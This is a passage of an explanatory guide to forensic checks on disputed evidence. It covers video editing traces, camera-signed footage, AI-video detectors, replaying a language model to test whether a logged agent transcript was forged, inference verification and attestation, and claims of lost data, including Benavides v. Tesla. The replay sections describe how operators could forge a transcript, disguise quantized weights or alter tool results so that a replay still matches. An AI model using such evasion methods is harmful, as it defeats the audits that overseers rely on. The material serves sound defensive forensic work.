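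Deleting frames can leave another trace. Suppose a camera stores a complete frame at the start of every group of 12, at frames 1, 13 and 25. Someone deletes frames 5, 6 and 7 and saves the video again with the same group length. The old frame 13 is now frame 10, in the middle of a new group. Frames from the same original group share some compression errors, so the editing program can predict one from another fairly well. Prediction is worse across an old group boundary, so the program has to store a larger correction there. These corrections appear every 12 frames, at frames 10, 22 and 34. Deleting 12 or 24 frames would keep the old and new groups aligned and avoid this trace.

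Double compression does not prove editing, because a recorder may compress video again when a user exports it, and many messaging services also recompress video. The examiner should therefore compare the questioned clip with a test recording exported in the same way. *FrameProv* (2020) cautions that newer video formats smooth away some of these traces, and that the many combinations of formats make double compression hard to detect.

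Published error rates are therefore of limited use unless the study used the same format and settings as the recording in question. A laboratory can measure its own error rates by testing, for example, 50 untouched and 50 edited recordings from the same recorder model. If it wrongly flags none of the untouched recordings, its false-alarm rate is probably below about 6 percent, by the same 3/n rule that applies to samples of log entries.

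### Video signed in the camera

A camera that signs its own video gives the examiner much stronger evidence of integrity. ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026), from an industry group that sets standards for network cameras, describes how. The camera hashes each compressed frame F together with the complete frame I that starts its group:

h(F) = H(H(I) ‖ H(F))

It then signs a record containing the group's hashes, the hash of the previous group's first frame, a running counter, and the start and end times. It embeds the signed record in the video stream, in a field that ordinary players ignore.

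If someone removes three frames from a group, the remaining frames still match the list, and the list identifies the missing ones. If someone removes two whole groups, the signed counter might jump from 118 to 121, and the link to the previous group fails. Some cameras leave out the list to save space, so an examiner can tell that a group has changed but not which frames.

| Verdict from the checking software | Meaning | Possible innocent cause of a problem |
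|---|---|---|
| Authentic | All hashes match, and the order is correct | None needed |
| Authentic with missing NAL units | Pieces of compressed video are absent | Lost network packets |
| Not signed | The file contains no signed records | Nobody switched on signing, or an export removed the records |
| Not authentic | Any other failure | The export compressed the video again |

Cutting off the end of a recording leaves the rest valid, as with a hash chain, so the examiner should compare the last signed time with the recorder's log. A few unsigned seconds at the end are normal, because the camera can sign a group only after recording it. The signature doesn't cover sound or some blocks of display settings that can affect the picture. The signed times come from the camera's clock, which may be wrong.

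ONVIF's media signing specification covers only changes made after the video leaves the device, but ONVIF's guide for users, *Media Signing Add-on*, describes signing as proof that nobody has altered the video since it left the sensor. Malicious software inside the camera could alter the picture before the camera signs it. The standard also allows separate video encoders to sign, and an encoder would sign a recording from a player just as it would a live picture from a camera.

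Few investigators will have ONVIF-signed footage for some time, because the standard is still a release candidate and ONVIF expects to finish it at the end of 2026. The camera maker Axis already offers its own version, but an administrator has to enable it, according to Axis' *Signed Video* documentation.

Security Today's *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video* (2025) reports that ONVIF is working with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition's standard, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record of a file's origin and later edits. This could help when police blur bystanders' faces, which breaks the camera's signature on the affected frames, because a credential can record the change. A missing credential proves little, because many programs remove credentials when they save a file.

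Each camera has its own signing key, which it should keep in secure hardware. Someone who steals the key can sign fake footage as if it came from that camera and give it any date, including one before the theft. To rely on a clip signed with that key, the examiner would need an outside record, such as a hash of the clip that another party received before the theft. Footage from other cameras isn't affected unless the same weakness exposed their keys too.

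A forger can get fake footage signed without the camera's key by pointing the camera at a monitor that shows it. Every check of the signature will pass because the camera did record those frames. The examiner can look for reflections, the edges of the screen, a fine grid from its pixels, or a flicker that doesn't fit the room's lighting. If the camera is fixed, someone has to put the screen in front of it, and another camera may have recorded this.

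### AI-generated and AI-enhanced footage

Detectors of AI-generated video can be very accurate on some test collections. *Preserving Forgery Artifacts* (2026) reports 97.2 percent accuracy. Detectors often do much worse on videos from generators that weren't in their training data, and an examiner should expect to face such videos.

The detector in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) reached 86 percent accuracy on one unfamiliar generator but only 36.61 percent on one category of videos made by animating a still image. This is worrying for surveillance cases because a forger could animate a real frame of the room. In *CoCoVideo* (2026), a detector tested on an unfamiliar collection recognised 84.8 percent of real videos but only 23.55 percent of fake ones. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) tested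 three general video classifiers on 11 generators that it lists as closed-source. The classifiers' average AUCs were between 0.52 and 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and on one generator all three did considerably worse than chance.

A detector that catches more fakes can also flag more real videos as fake. The main detector in *G2VD* (2026) scored 91.9 percent overall on unfamiliar data, 25 percentage points above the best earlier method. But it flagged about one in five real videos in one collection as fake. Its accuracy there was 79.9 percent, compared with 93.6 percent for the model it was built on. At that error rate, if one surveillance clip in 100 were fake, only about one in 21 flagged clips would be fake, even if the detector caught every fake.

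Sharing a clip on social media makes fakes even harder to detect. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) collected 1,830 real videos and 16,056 generated ones. When the researchers simulated the effects of social media on the videos, specially trained models went from detecting 46.0 percent of the fakes to 1.4 percent. Some of these models had relied on timestamps, a poor clue for judging footage with an on-screen clock. People were also unreliable, as all five reviewers judged 633 of the fakes to be real.

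An examiner should therefore give little weight to a detector's verdict of "real" or "fake" on its own. *An Agentic ENF Framework* recommends seeking positive evidence that a recording is genuine, which is usually more productive. For the office clip, that evidence would be the original file on the recorder, a matching event log, the camera's sensor pattern, and footage of the same people from a corridor camera.

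AI enhancement can add false detail to real footage. Suppose a camera is too far away to separate four neighbouring points and records only their average brightness, 100. The points could all have been 100, or two could have been 50 and two 150, and the average alone isn't enough to determine which is correct. An AI enhancer fills in whatever was most common in similar training images, so it can turn a blurred number plate into a sharp but wrong one. Brightening a picture doesn't invent detail, and combining several frames can recover real detail because each frame samples the scene slightly differently.

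Enhanced footage may help investigators decide where to look, but an examiner shouldn't identify a face or read a number plate from it. The report should include the original frames and the name, version and settings of the enhancement program. Some phones apply AI processing while recording, so even an original file may contain detail that the sensor didn't capture.

### How examiners word their conclusions

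SWGDE gives three possible results for an examination: "consistent with an original", "inconsistent with an original", and "inconclusive". Examiners should avoid language that implies certainty, except when describing known alterations or deletions. They should also explain any finding that points against their opinion and have a second qualified examiner review the work.

A finding of "consistent with an original" does not rule out forgery, because a forgery that left no detectable trace would get the same result. The strength of the finding depends on which tests the examiner could run. A clip that matches test recordings in structure, has no missing frames and contains the camera's sensor pattern warrants more confidence than a silent, heavily compressed clip for which only the file structure was available. Ferrara and colleagues recommend converting sensor-noise scores into likelihood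 ratios so that a court can combine them with the other evidence.

Footage can be "inconsistent with an original" without being false. If the office clip has a converted file structure and two rounds of compression but no sign of missing or altered frames, the examiner should report all of these findings, and name the export software if a test recording reproduces the same traces.

SWGDE also points out that an original recording can show a staged scene. In the email case, genuine footage might show Alvarez leaving the office at 10:35 and someone else sitting down at the laptop. That would be strong evidence against the transcript's account of who gave approval. But unless the footage showed the screen, the examiner would still need the laptop's logs to establish whether that person clicked the confirmation.

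## Re-running a model to check its recorded outputs

Suppose the agent's recorded reasoning contains the sentence "Alvarez has approved this email" just before the agent sends tx-23, and the auditor suspects the operator of adding the sentence later. If investigators have the preserved model, they can run it on the logged inputs and check whether it could have produced that sentence. Engineers call this replay.

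"Replay" can also mean reconstructing a run from sealed records instead of calling a live model with the recorded inputs. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, uses "forensic replay" in this sense. Reconstruction puts the records in order but doesn't test whether the recorded outputs are plausible, which requires running the model.

### What replay needs

| Needed | What goes wrong without it |
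|---|---|
| Model weights, in the exact file that ran | Another version gives the same words different probabilities |
| Exact input tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) | Software can split the same text in more than one way, which changes the model's output |
| Sampling settings and random seed | The investigator can't repeat the random choices between likely words |
| Software and hardware versions | Rounding differs, so a correct replay can still give different text |
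| Logged results of tool calls | The model reacts to today's web page or file instead of the one it received at the time |

Even the right weights may not be enough for the first row. Operators often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that honest quantization of the same weights could produce three different files, none of which matched the published file. Investigators therefore need the quantized file the operator ran, not a new one made from the original weights.

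Small differences in the input can also make it look as if a different model produced the output. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compared their own copy of the open model Llama 3.1 8B with five public services running it. Two of the services that diverged most had wrapped each request in an older template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

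To re-run an agent, the investigator gives the model the logged tool results instead of calling the tools again. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a rerun with logged results tests something different from a rerun with live tools. Logged results are right for checking a transcript, while live tools show how the agent would behave now. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, adds that the harness may assemble the model's input slightly differently on each run, because the agent's memory files and documents change. This is another reason to save each request as the harness sent it.

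Feeding the logged text, including the model's own logged output, into the model is better than having it generate the whole run again. The model calculates how probable each possible next token was at every position, and the investigator compares these probabilities with the tokens in the log. With this method, one early difference can't make the rest of the replay diverge from the log. According to Karvonen and colleagues, processing text this way is also often three to five times as fast as generating it.

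### Why identical runs differ

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Keeping three significant digits, for example:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that the same prompt can produce different outputs mainly because servers process requests from many users together in batches of varying size. The size of the batch affects how the GPU divides up each sum, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server was. Given exactly the same set of requests, a typical server produces exactly the same outputs. The unpredictable order in which a GPU's many cores finish is a common explanation for varying outputs, but it is not the main cause.

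The company, an AI developer, asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. The 1,000 responses included 80 different answers. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". A difference of this kind between a replay and the log is therefore not evidence of tampering.

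Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the GPU routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of these routines and 26 seconds without them.

The two main open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes, but these don't guarantee an exact replay. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested each program by having it generate a response and then process the same text all at once, as an investigator would. The table shows at how many of 384 positions the model's scores for the next token were identical to the last bit in both passes. FA3 and Triton are two versions of the GPU code for one part of the calculation.

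| Program and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

Most of these mismatches would not change the chosen token, since they may affect only the last digits of a score. The researchers' own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved mathematically that its scheduling and memory management can't affect the scores.

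Few disputed logs will come from a system that produces deterministic output, because operators have had good reason to avoid the loss of speed. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output cut the speed of a whole batch by 56 percent, and *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74 percent. The slowdown is shrinking. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. Exact replay is easiest for an agent whose model ran on the firm's own machine and handled one request at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that such a model replays exactly with a fixed seed.

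### Comparing tokens under the same seed

If investigators can't replay a run exactly, they can measure how much the log differs from the replay and compare that with the differences rounding normally causes. The most sensitive method that needs no special records uses the random seed.

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ. Many serving programs then add random noise, g, multiplied by the temperature T, and pick the token with the highest total:

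z = ℓ + T × g

The seed determines the noise, so an investigator who has the seed can calculate the same totals. Suppose the temperature is 1 and three tokens are in contention:

| Token | Score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| refused | 4.2 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| pending | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.7 |

The model should have produced "refused", even though "approved" had the higher score before the noise. If the log contains "approved", the gap is 5.6 − 5.3 = 0.3. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only one or two tokens in 1,000 had a gap above 0.12. One gap of 0.3 could occur by chance in a long transcript, but several in one sentence would be much harder to attribute to rounding.

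In these tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The researchers then tested whether the method could detect incorrect settings. On Qwen3-30B, their most difficult model, it detected weights quantized to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The AUC for false-alarm rates below 1 percent was 0.977 after 300 tokens and 1.0 after 1,000. When the honest runs came from several types of GPU, the method failed to detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 even after 10,000 tokens.

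The test most like a forged passage used the right model with the wrong seed, which produces text that the model could have written but didn't write on that occasion. The AUC rose from 0.87 for 10 tokens to 0.98 for 30 and 0.9999 for 100. Re-running the model should therefore expose a forged paragraph but may miss a forged one-word answer such as "yes".

Averaging scores over a whole transcript can hide a short insertion. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that affected 1 percent of tokens, and on Qwen3-30B they could not detect it by averaging scores. They detected it by counting only the rarest, largest gaps, but this took 10,000 tokens. Investigators should score the disputed passage separately.

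At temperature 0 there is no noise, so investigators don't need a seed. At other temperatures, the method fails if nobody recorded the seed or the provider doesn't disclose how its software uses it.

### How probable is the logged passage?

Without the seed, an investigator can still calculate the probability the model assigned to the logged text. The usual measure is surprisal, s = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the logged token. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and less probable tokens have higher surprisal. The figures below are invented.

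| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Alvarez | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| has | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| approved | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| this | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| email | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| . | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Whole passage | 0.000025 | 10.59 |

The model would have written this sentence at this point about once in 40,000 attempts. Almost any specific sentence is improbable, so the investigator has to compare that probability with the probability of the model's typical output. Suppose the model's output has an average negative log-probability (natural log) of 0.5 per token, or 3.0 for six tokens, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 20. The logged sentence is then about 2,000 times less probable than a typical six-token passage from the model.

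Even this doesn't make forgery 2,000 times more likely than an honest log, because models regularly write unusual passages. The investigator can have the model generate 1,000 six-token passages in similar situations and count how many score at least 10.59. If 30 do, then about 3 percent of genuine passages are this surprising, and an investigator who searched a genuine transcript of 2,000 six-token passages for surprising text would find about 60.

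The result counts for more if the sentence was already in dispute. If 60 percent of forged sentences would score this high, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.03 = 20, which would raise a 10 percent suspicion of forgery to 69 percent. This isn't proof, but it is a good reason to look for a backup or an outside checkpoint.

A missing document or the wrong system prompt can also make genuine text look improbable. If the agent was quoting an email that isn't in the preserved input, the replayed model is likely to give those words a low probability. The wrong model version tends to raise surprisal throughout the run, so the investigator should check whether other passages score normally.

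Investigators can also test a disputed sentence against the text that follows it. If somebody inserted the sentence later, the model wrote the following lines without it. The investigator can calculate the probability of those lines with and without the sentence. If they are much more probable without it, insertion becomes more likely. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) measures a related effect by replacing words in a model's output while the model is still generating it, and treats a sustained rise in surprisal afterwards as a sign of disturbance.

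A normal score doesn't prove that a record is authentic either, because a forger can have the same model write the false sentence. Karvonen and colleagues also found that an operator could disguise quantized weights by adjusting the temperature until the average surprisal looked normal. This reduced detection by average surprisal to almost chance, but the comparison under a shared seed still detected them.

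### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output, reveal more than the chosen tokens do, because two models may pick the same token after quite different calculations. Storing every activation takes too much space, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest values from the last layer at every 32nd token and compresses each set into 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. An investigator recomputes the values from the logged text and compares them with the stored ones, allowing for small differences.

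In honest runs on different GPUs and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in magnitude. When the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompt, such as one to always praise tacos, at least 67 values differed. With the limit set at 38 differing values, TOPLOC detected every changed model and prompt they tried and raised no false alarms. The method could help an investigator who suspects somebody removed an instruction from a transcript. However, Ong and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt or slight retraining of a model are much harder to detect.

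Checking took 81 milliseconds in a test with a 13-billion-parameter model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used the method while training a model on many contributors' computers. The organisers could check the work up to 100 times faster than the contributors produced it, and could save more time by checking only a random selection.

Karvonen and colleagues' version combines the activations using random weights that both sides know. On Qwen3-30B, it detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from only two tokens. Investigators should also record the hardware, because to detect a subtler change in how the server stored its intermediate results, the method needed about 0.3 bytes per token when both sides used the same type of GPU and 7.25 when they used different types.

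These fingerprints have to exist before the dispute, and they don't prove that the model wrote the text. An operator who has the model can invent a sentence, run it through the model and save a matching fingerprint. For this reason, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods proofs of "reconstructability". *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out that even a cryptographic commitment made at the time only stops the provider from changing its account later, since the provider can commit to the output of the wrong model. As with log checkpoints, sending the fingerprint to an outside auditor at the time would at least limit when somebody could have invented the sentence.

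### When the provider keeps the weights

All these methods require the weights. Without them, an outsider can send a service many simple questions and compare the distribution of its answers with that of a known model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does this with one-token answers. It cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. The model name in a log is therefore weak evidence of which model ran. But such a test covers only the current service, and the provider may have changed the model since the incident.

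In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a short record of each token choice as it serves a request. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and then demands a proof that the choices are close enough to those of the promised model. The researchers set the limits on how far the choices may differ so that fewer than one honest request in 100,000 should fail. They estimated that rate with a statistical model because none of the thousands of honest requests they tested failed.

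| Deviation | Share of requests detected |
|---|---|
| A smaller model in place of the promised one | 42% to 99% |
| 8-bit weights in place of 16-bit | 1.3% to 10.3% |

An auditor can check thousands of requests, so these rates are high enough to expose a provider that cheats regularly. They are not enough to show that a single disputed reply is genuine, because in the worst case a substituted model could pass more than half the time. Keeping the records slowed the servers by 1 percent or less, but producing each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer.

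Cryptographers are also developing proofs that let anyone verify a calculation without repeating it. Proving times have fallen quickly. The earlier system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (2026) takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token, partly because it uses a faster GPU, but its proofs don't keep the weights secret. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved a coding assistant's whole run in about 100 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds.

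Investigators need to check what such a proof covers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) saves time by proving only a random sample of the calculation. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and a forged sentence could still fit within a tenth of a long reply. Sampling is reasonable for the system's purpose, which is to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, but it would do little to settle who wrote a single sentence such as "Alvarez has approved this email".

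### What replay cannot establish

A successful replay shows that the model could have produced the logged output from the logged input, but not that the input was true. In the experiment where Dai and colleagues changed failed software tests to passes before the result reached the model, replay would not have detected the change, because the model did receive the false result. A forger can exploit the same weakness by changing a tool result in the transcript, running the model from that point and saving its new output, so that every token matches on replay.

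Replay also can't show that the harness carried out a tool call. It may confirm that the model generated a call to email press@example.net, but only the gateway's log or the recipient's mailbox can show that the email went out. According to Song, even a cryptographic proof of the model's work doesn't cover whether tool results are true.

Investigators often can't attempt a replay because they can't obtain the model. METR, for example, had no access to the main model when it examined the transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion. A provider can offer to run the replay itself, but if its conduct is in question, an outside expert should at least choose the passages and watch the test.

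Hidden reasoning is another obstacle to re-running a model. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, providers increasingly encrypt a model's reasoning and release only a model-written summary. The original reasoning was part of the input for everything the model produced afterward, so re-running the model with the summary instead gives the wrong probabilities. The investigator needs the provider to decrypt the original.

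### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can provide evidence of which software ran, even if nobody outside the company can rerun the model. Some processors can isolate a program and encrypt its memory so that the machine's administrator can't read or change it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protection to the model's calculations. Guo and colleagues report that this slows one such GPU, the H100, by about 20 percent.

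An investigator can compare the signed measurement with the hash of the harness and model that the operator claims to have used. If the key that signs the log also never leaves the isolated program, a valid signature connects the log to that software. The operator could then no longer edit a transcript and sign it with a copy of the key.

The measurement describes the software at launch. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which applies a related technique to Linux computers, notes that measuring files as they load can't detect code injected into a running program's memory. Song objects that attestation also depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware. The GPU version doesn't cover some other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs.

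Physical access is a more serious problem in an investigation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one of these technologies, cites three attacks published in 2025 and 2026 that defeat the protection by interfering with a machine's memory. *PAL*M* (2026), which applies attestation to generative models, leaves physical attacks out of scope and assumes that the GPU is trustworthy. These assumptions are sensible for a customer worried about remote intruders, but weaker when the suspect is the operator, who may have the machine in its own server room.

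An investigator should ask who had physical access to the machine, whether its firmware had known weaknesses at the time, and when the hardware signed the measurement. A measurement from January is no evidence of what ran on 6 March if the machine restarted in between.

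## Testing a claim that the data is corrupted or lost

The methods described so far all require a record to examine. Investigators who ask for one may be told that the data is corrupted, and people tend to accept this answer because it sounds technical. It can mean that a disk failed, a program displayed an error message, somebody deleted the file, or just that a search found nothing. In several of these cases the data still exists.

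### Five claims in one sentence

"The data is corrupted and we can't get it back" combines five claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What an outside team needs | Confirmed if | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data once existed | Look for traces of its creation | An image of the device; records from connected systems | A surviving entry gives the file's name and its size or hash | The system was off, or nobody had set it to record such data |
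| It was in a known place | Run the same software and see where it saves a test file | The software version and settings in use at the time | The test file lands there, and a directory or index lists the missing one | The software saves such files elsewhere |
| It cannot now be read | Read a copy with several programs | The image, the exact error message, a description of the file format | Every program fails at the same point | One program reads it and the contents pass their checks |
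| A fault caused this | Compare the damage with error records and access logs | The drive's health record, system logs, account logs | A fault at the same time and address fits the damage | The logs show a deletion, or the file is intact |
| No other copy survives | Search every system the data passed through | A list of uploads, backups and recipients, and the right to supervise the search | A tested search of every such system finds nothing | A matching copy turns up |

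The investigator should judge each claim separately as supported, contradicted or undecidable, the same verdicts used for a policy claim, because a file can be unreadable on one machine while an intact copy exists on another. The investigator also needs proof that the data ever existed. In the email case, a firm whose software never recorded approvals might say the approval record was corrupted because that is less embarrassing than admitting there never was one.

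The last claim is the hardest to support, because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless it reliably finds files that exist. Investigators can measure this by having the operator run the same search for 20 files that are known to exist. If it finds all 20, it probably misses no more than about 15 percent of such files, by the 3/n rule. This estimate applies only to files like the 20 tested. For example, a search that relies on an index can find every correctly indexed file and still miss one that has dropped out of the index.

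### The order of work

Suppose the firm's harness keeps its transcripts in a SQLite database, and the operator says that the transcript for 6 March is corrupted.

Investigators should make a forensic image of the storage first, because opening the database could change it. SQLite can keep its newest entries in a separate file whose name ends in "-wal". The program that closes the database normally merges this file into the main one and deletes it. An investigator who copies only the main file may lose the latest entries and conclude that they never existed. A forensic image captures both files, along with the deleted areas that later steps depend on.

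The investigator tries to reproduce the read error by opening a working copy in the version of the program that first reported it. The investigator writes down the exact message, because many messages that people describe as corruption mean something else. If the copy opens normally, the problem was not in the data but elsewhere, perhaps in the original machine's memory or the account's permissions. The operator should also be able to say who saw the error, when, and in which program.

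| Message | Usual meaning | Is it evidence of damage? |
|---|---|---|
| "No such file or directory" | The name is not where the program looked | No. Somebody may have moved, renamed or deleted the file |
| "Permission denied" | The account may not open the file | No |
| "Database is locked" | Another program is using it | No |
| "File is not a database" | The file does not start as SQLite expects | Sometimes, but an encrypted file gives the same message |
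| "Database disk image is malformed" | The internal structure is inconsistent | Yes, though often only part of the file is affected |
| "Input/output error" | The device or connection did not deliver the data | Usually a hardware fault, which may be temporary |

A damaged file that one program can't read may still be readable with another. An ordinary program often stops reading at the first damaged part, but SQLite's recovery command ignores the damaged structure and collects whatever entries it can find. Suppose it recovers 5,190 of a transcript's 5,248 entries, and the 58 missing ones date from between 10:12 and 10:31. The file is corrupt, as the operator said, but the disputed approval at 10:40 is readable. The investigator then has to check the recovered entries against their numbering and any hashes, because recovery programs can also bring back entries that the software had properly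 deleted.

Investigators can inspect the deleted areas of the forensic image, which may still contain a whole deleted file, a fragment of it, or only a record of its name and size. Even that record is useful because it confirms that the file existed and gives the investigator something specific to ask for.

Many systems send their data elsewhere before deleting it, so investigators can look for transmitted copies and receipts. A log entry showing that an upload started proves only an attempt. An acknowledgement from the receiving server is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the server had the data at that time, and investigators can then search there. If the sender also recorded a hash of the file, they can check whether the file the recipient produces matches the one sent.

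The recipient will usually run that search itself. It should disclose the indexes and search terms it used, and also search by arrival time and file size in case an identifier is missing.

**Investigators should examine the cause last.** The obvious experiments, such as restarting the machine or running a repair program, can destroy evidence that the other steps need. By then the investigator may already have the data, and the cause matters only if someone's conduct is in dispute. If it is, the pattern of damage and the machine's error records help to distinguish a fault from a deliberate act.

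### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-documented corruption claim to fail these tests followed a fatal crash in Florida. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He was pressing the accelerator, which had taken the car to 62 miles per hour, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

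The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what the car had recorded. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee about them or apply its emergency brakes. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking, so data from the car's computer was central to the case.

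#### The upload and the visit to the service centre

After a crash, a Tesla packs its camera video and other data into one file, which the company calls a snapshot, and sends it to Tesla's servers. In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui reconstruct the events from court records. They report that this car sent its snapshot right after the collision at 9:14 p.m. and that a Tesla server acknowledged receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, removing the file's name and marking the space for reuse. According to testimony, Teslas do this routinely.

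Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol did not know about the upload when he began investigating. Much of what is public about his dealings with Tesla comes from the trial transcripts quoted in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*. Riso testified that he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena, and that the lawyer said a letter would be enough and told him what to put in it. Tesla sent him call logs and other data from the car's entertainment system, along with the owner's manual, but did not send the snapshot.

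In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, at a meeting the lawyer had arranged. One was the media control unit, which runs the central screen, and the other was the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. A technician plugged the media unit into another Tesla and copied data to Riso's thumb drive. Riso told the jury that the technician called it "corrupted" before handing the drive back.

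This corruption claim was hard to test because Riso's quoted testimony doesn't make clear which data the technician meant and gives no file name or error message, and nobody had made an image of either computer beforehand. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that powering up the computer starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that put the snapshot at risk.

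#### The search that found nothing

Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued the company in 2022. They began asking for the crash data in May 2023. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes in detail what happened next.

Tesla found video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. Its system normally lists each incoming snapshot under the Autopilot computer's identification number, then unpacks it and stores the files under a trip number. Tesla said it searched for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. It told the plaintiffs and, in 2024, the court that it had nothing more to produce.

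The car's own record of the acknowledgement would have contradicted that conclusion, but it was on the Autopilot computer, which the police still held. Tesla's search also wasn't enough to support the conclusion, because the two index numbers would be missing whether the data never arrived or arrived and lost its index entries. A search for files that arrived in the minutes after 9:14 p.m. might have shown which had happened.

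#### The copy of the Autopilot computer

The plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol in August 2024. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla proposed turning on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' technical adviser, a hacker known online as greentheonly who had spent years copying data from wrecked Teslas, strongly objected. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for access. Electrek writes that the court ordered a bit-for-bit image of the computer's flash memory. The sanctions order does not mention that ruling and describes a joint inspection of both units on 30 October 2024.

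After the inspection, Tesla supplied more log data from the media unit but still no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts worked from a copy of the Autopilot computer. Greentheonly opened the copy on a laptop and within minutes found the data that the car had marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received it. The experts recovered the entire snapshot. Greentheonly used it to make a video of what the car had detected, including another vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, the car was 1.9 and 1.3 seconds from impact at those distances.

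The Autopilot computer had probably spent most of the intervening five years in police storage without power. This would have helped preserve the unlinked file, because nothing could overwrite it while the unit was off. Electrek adds that Moore found the snapshot's file name, its hash and its exact location on Tesla's server. With those details, the plaintiffs could ask for that file instead of "all crash data".

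Tesla then found the snapshot on its servers. Tollefson (2025), in *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case*, reports that the family's lawyer Todd Poses remained sceptical of this reversal. Electrek cites server logs showing that the file had been there since 18:16 Pacific time on the day of the crash. That is 9:16 p.m. in Florida, two minutes after the collision. (Electrek's own chronology needs care. It says Tesla gave up the file in May 2025 as it faced a sanctions hearing, but the sanctions order, which records Tesla's admission that it had the data, is dated 14 April.)

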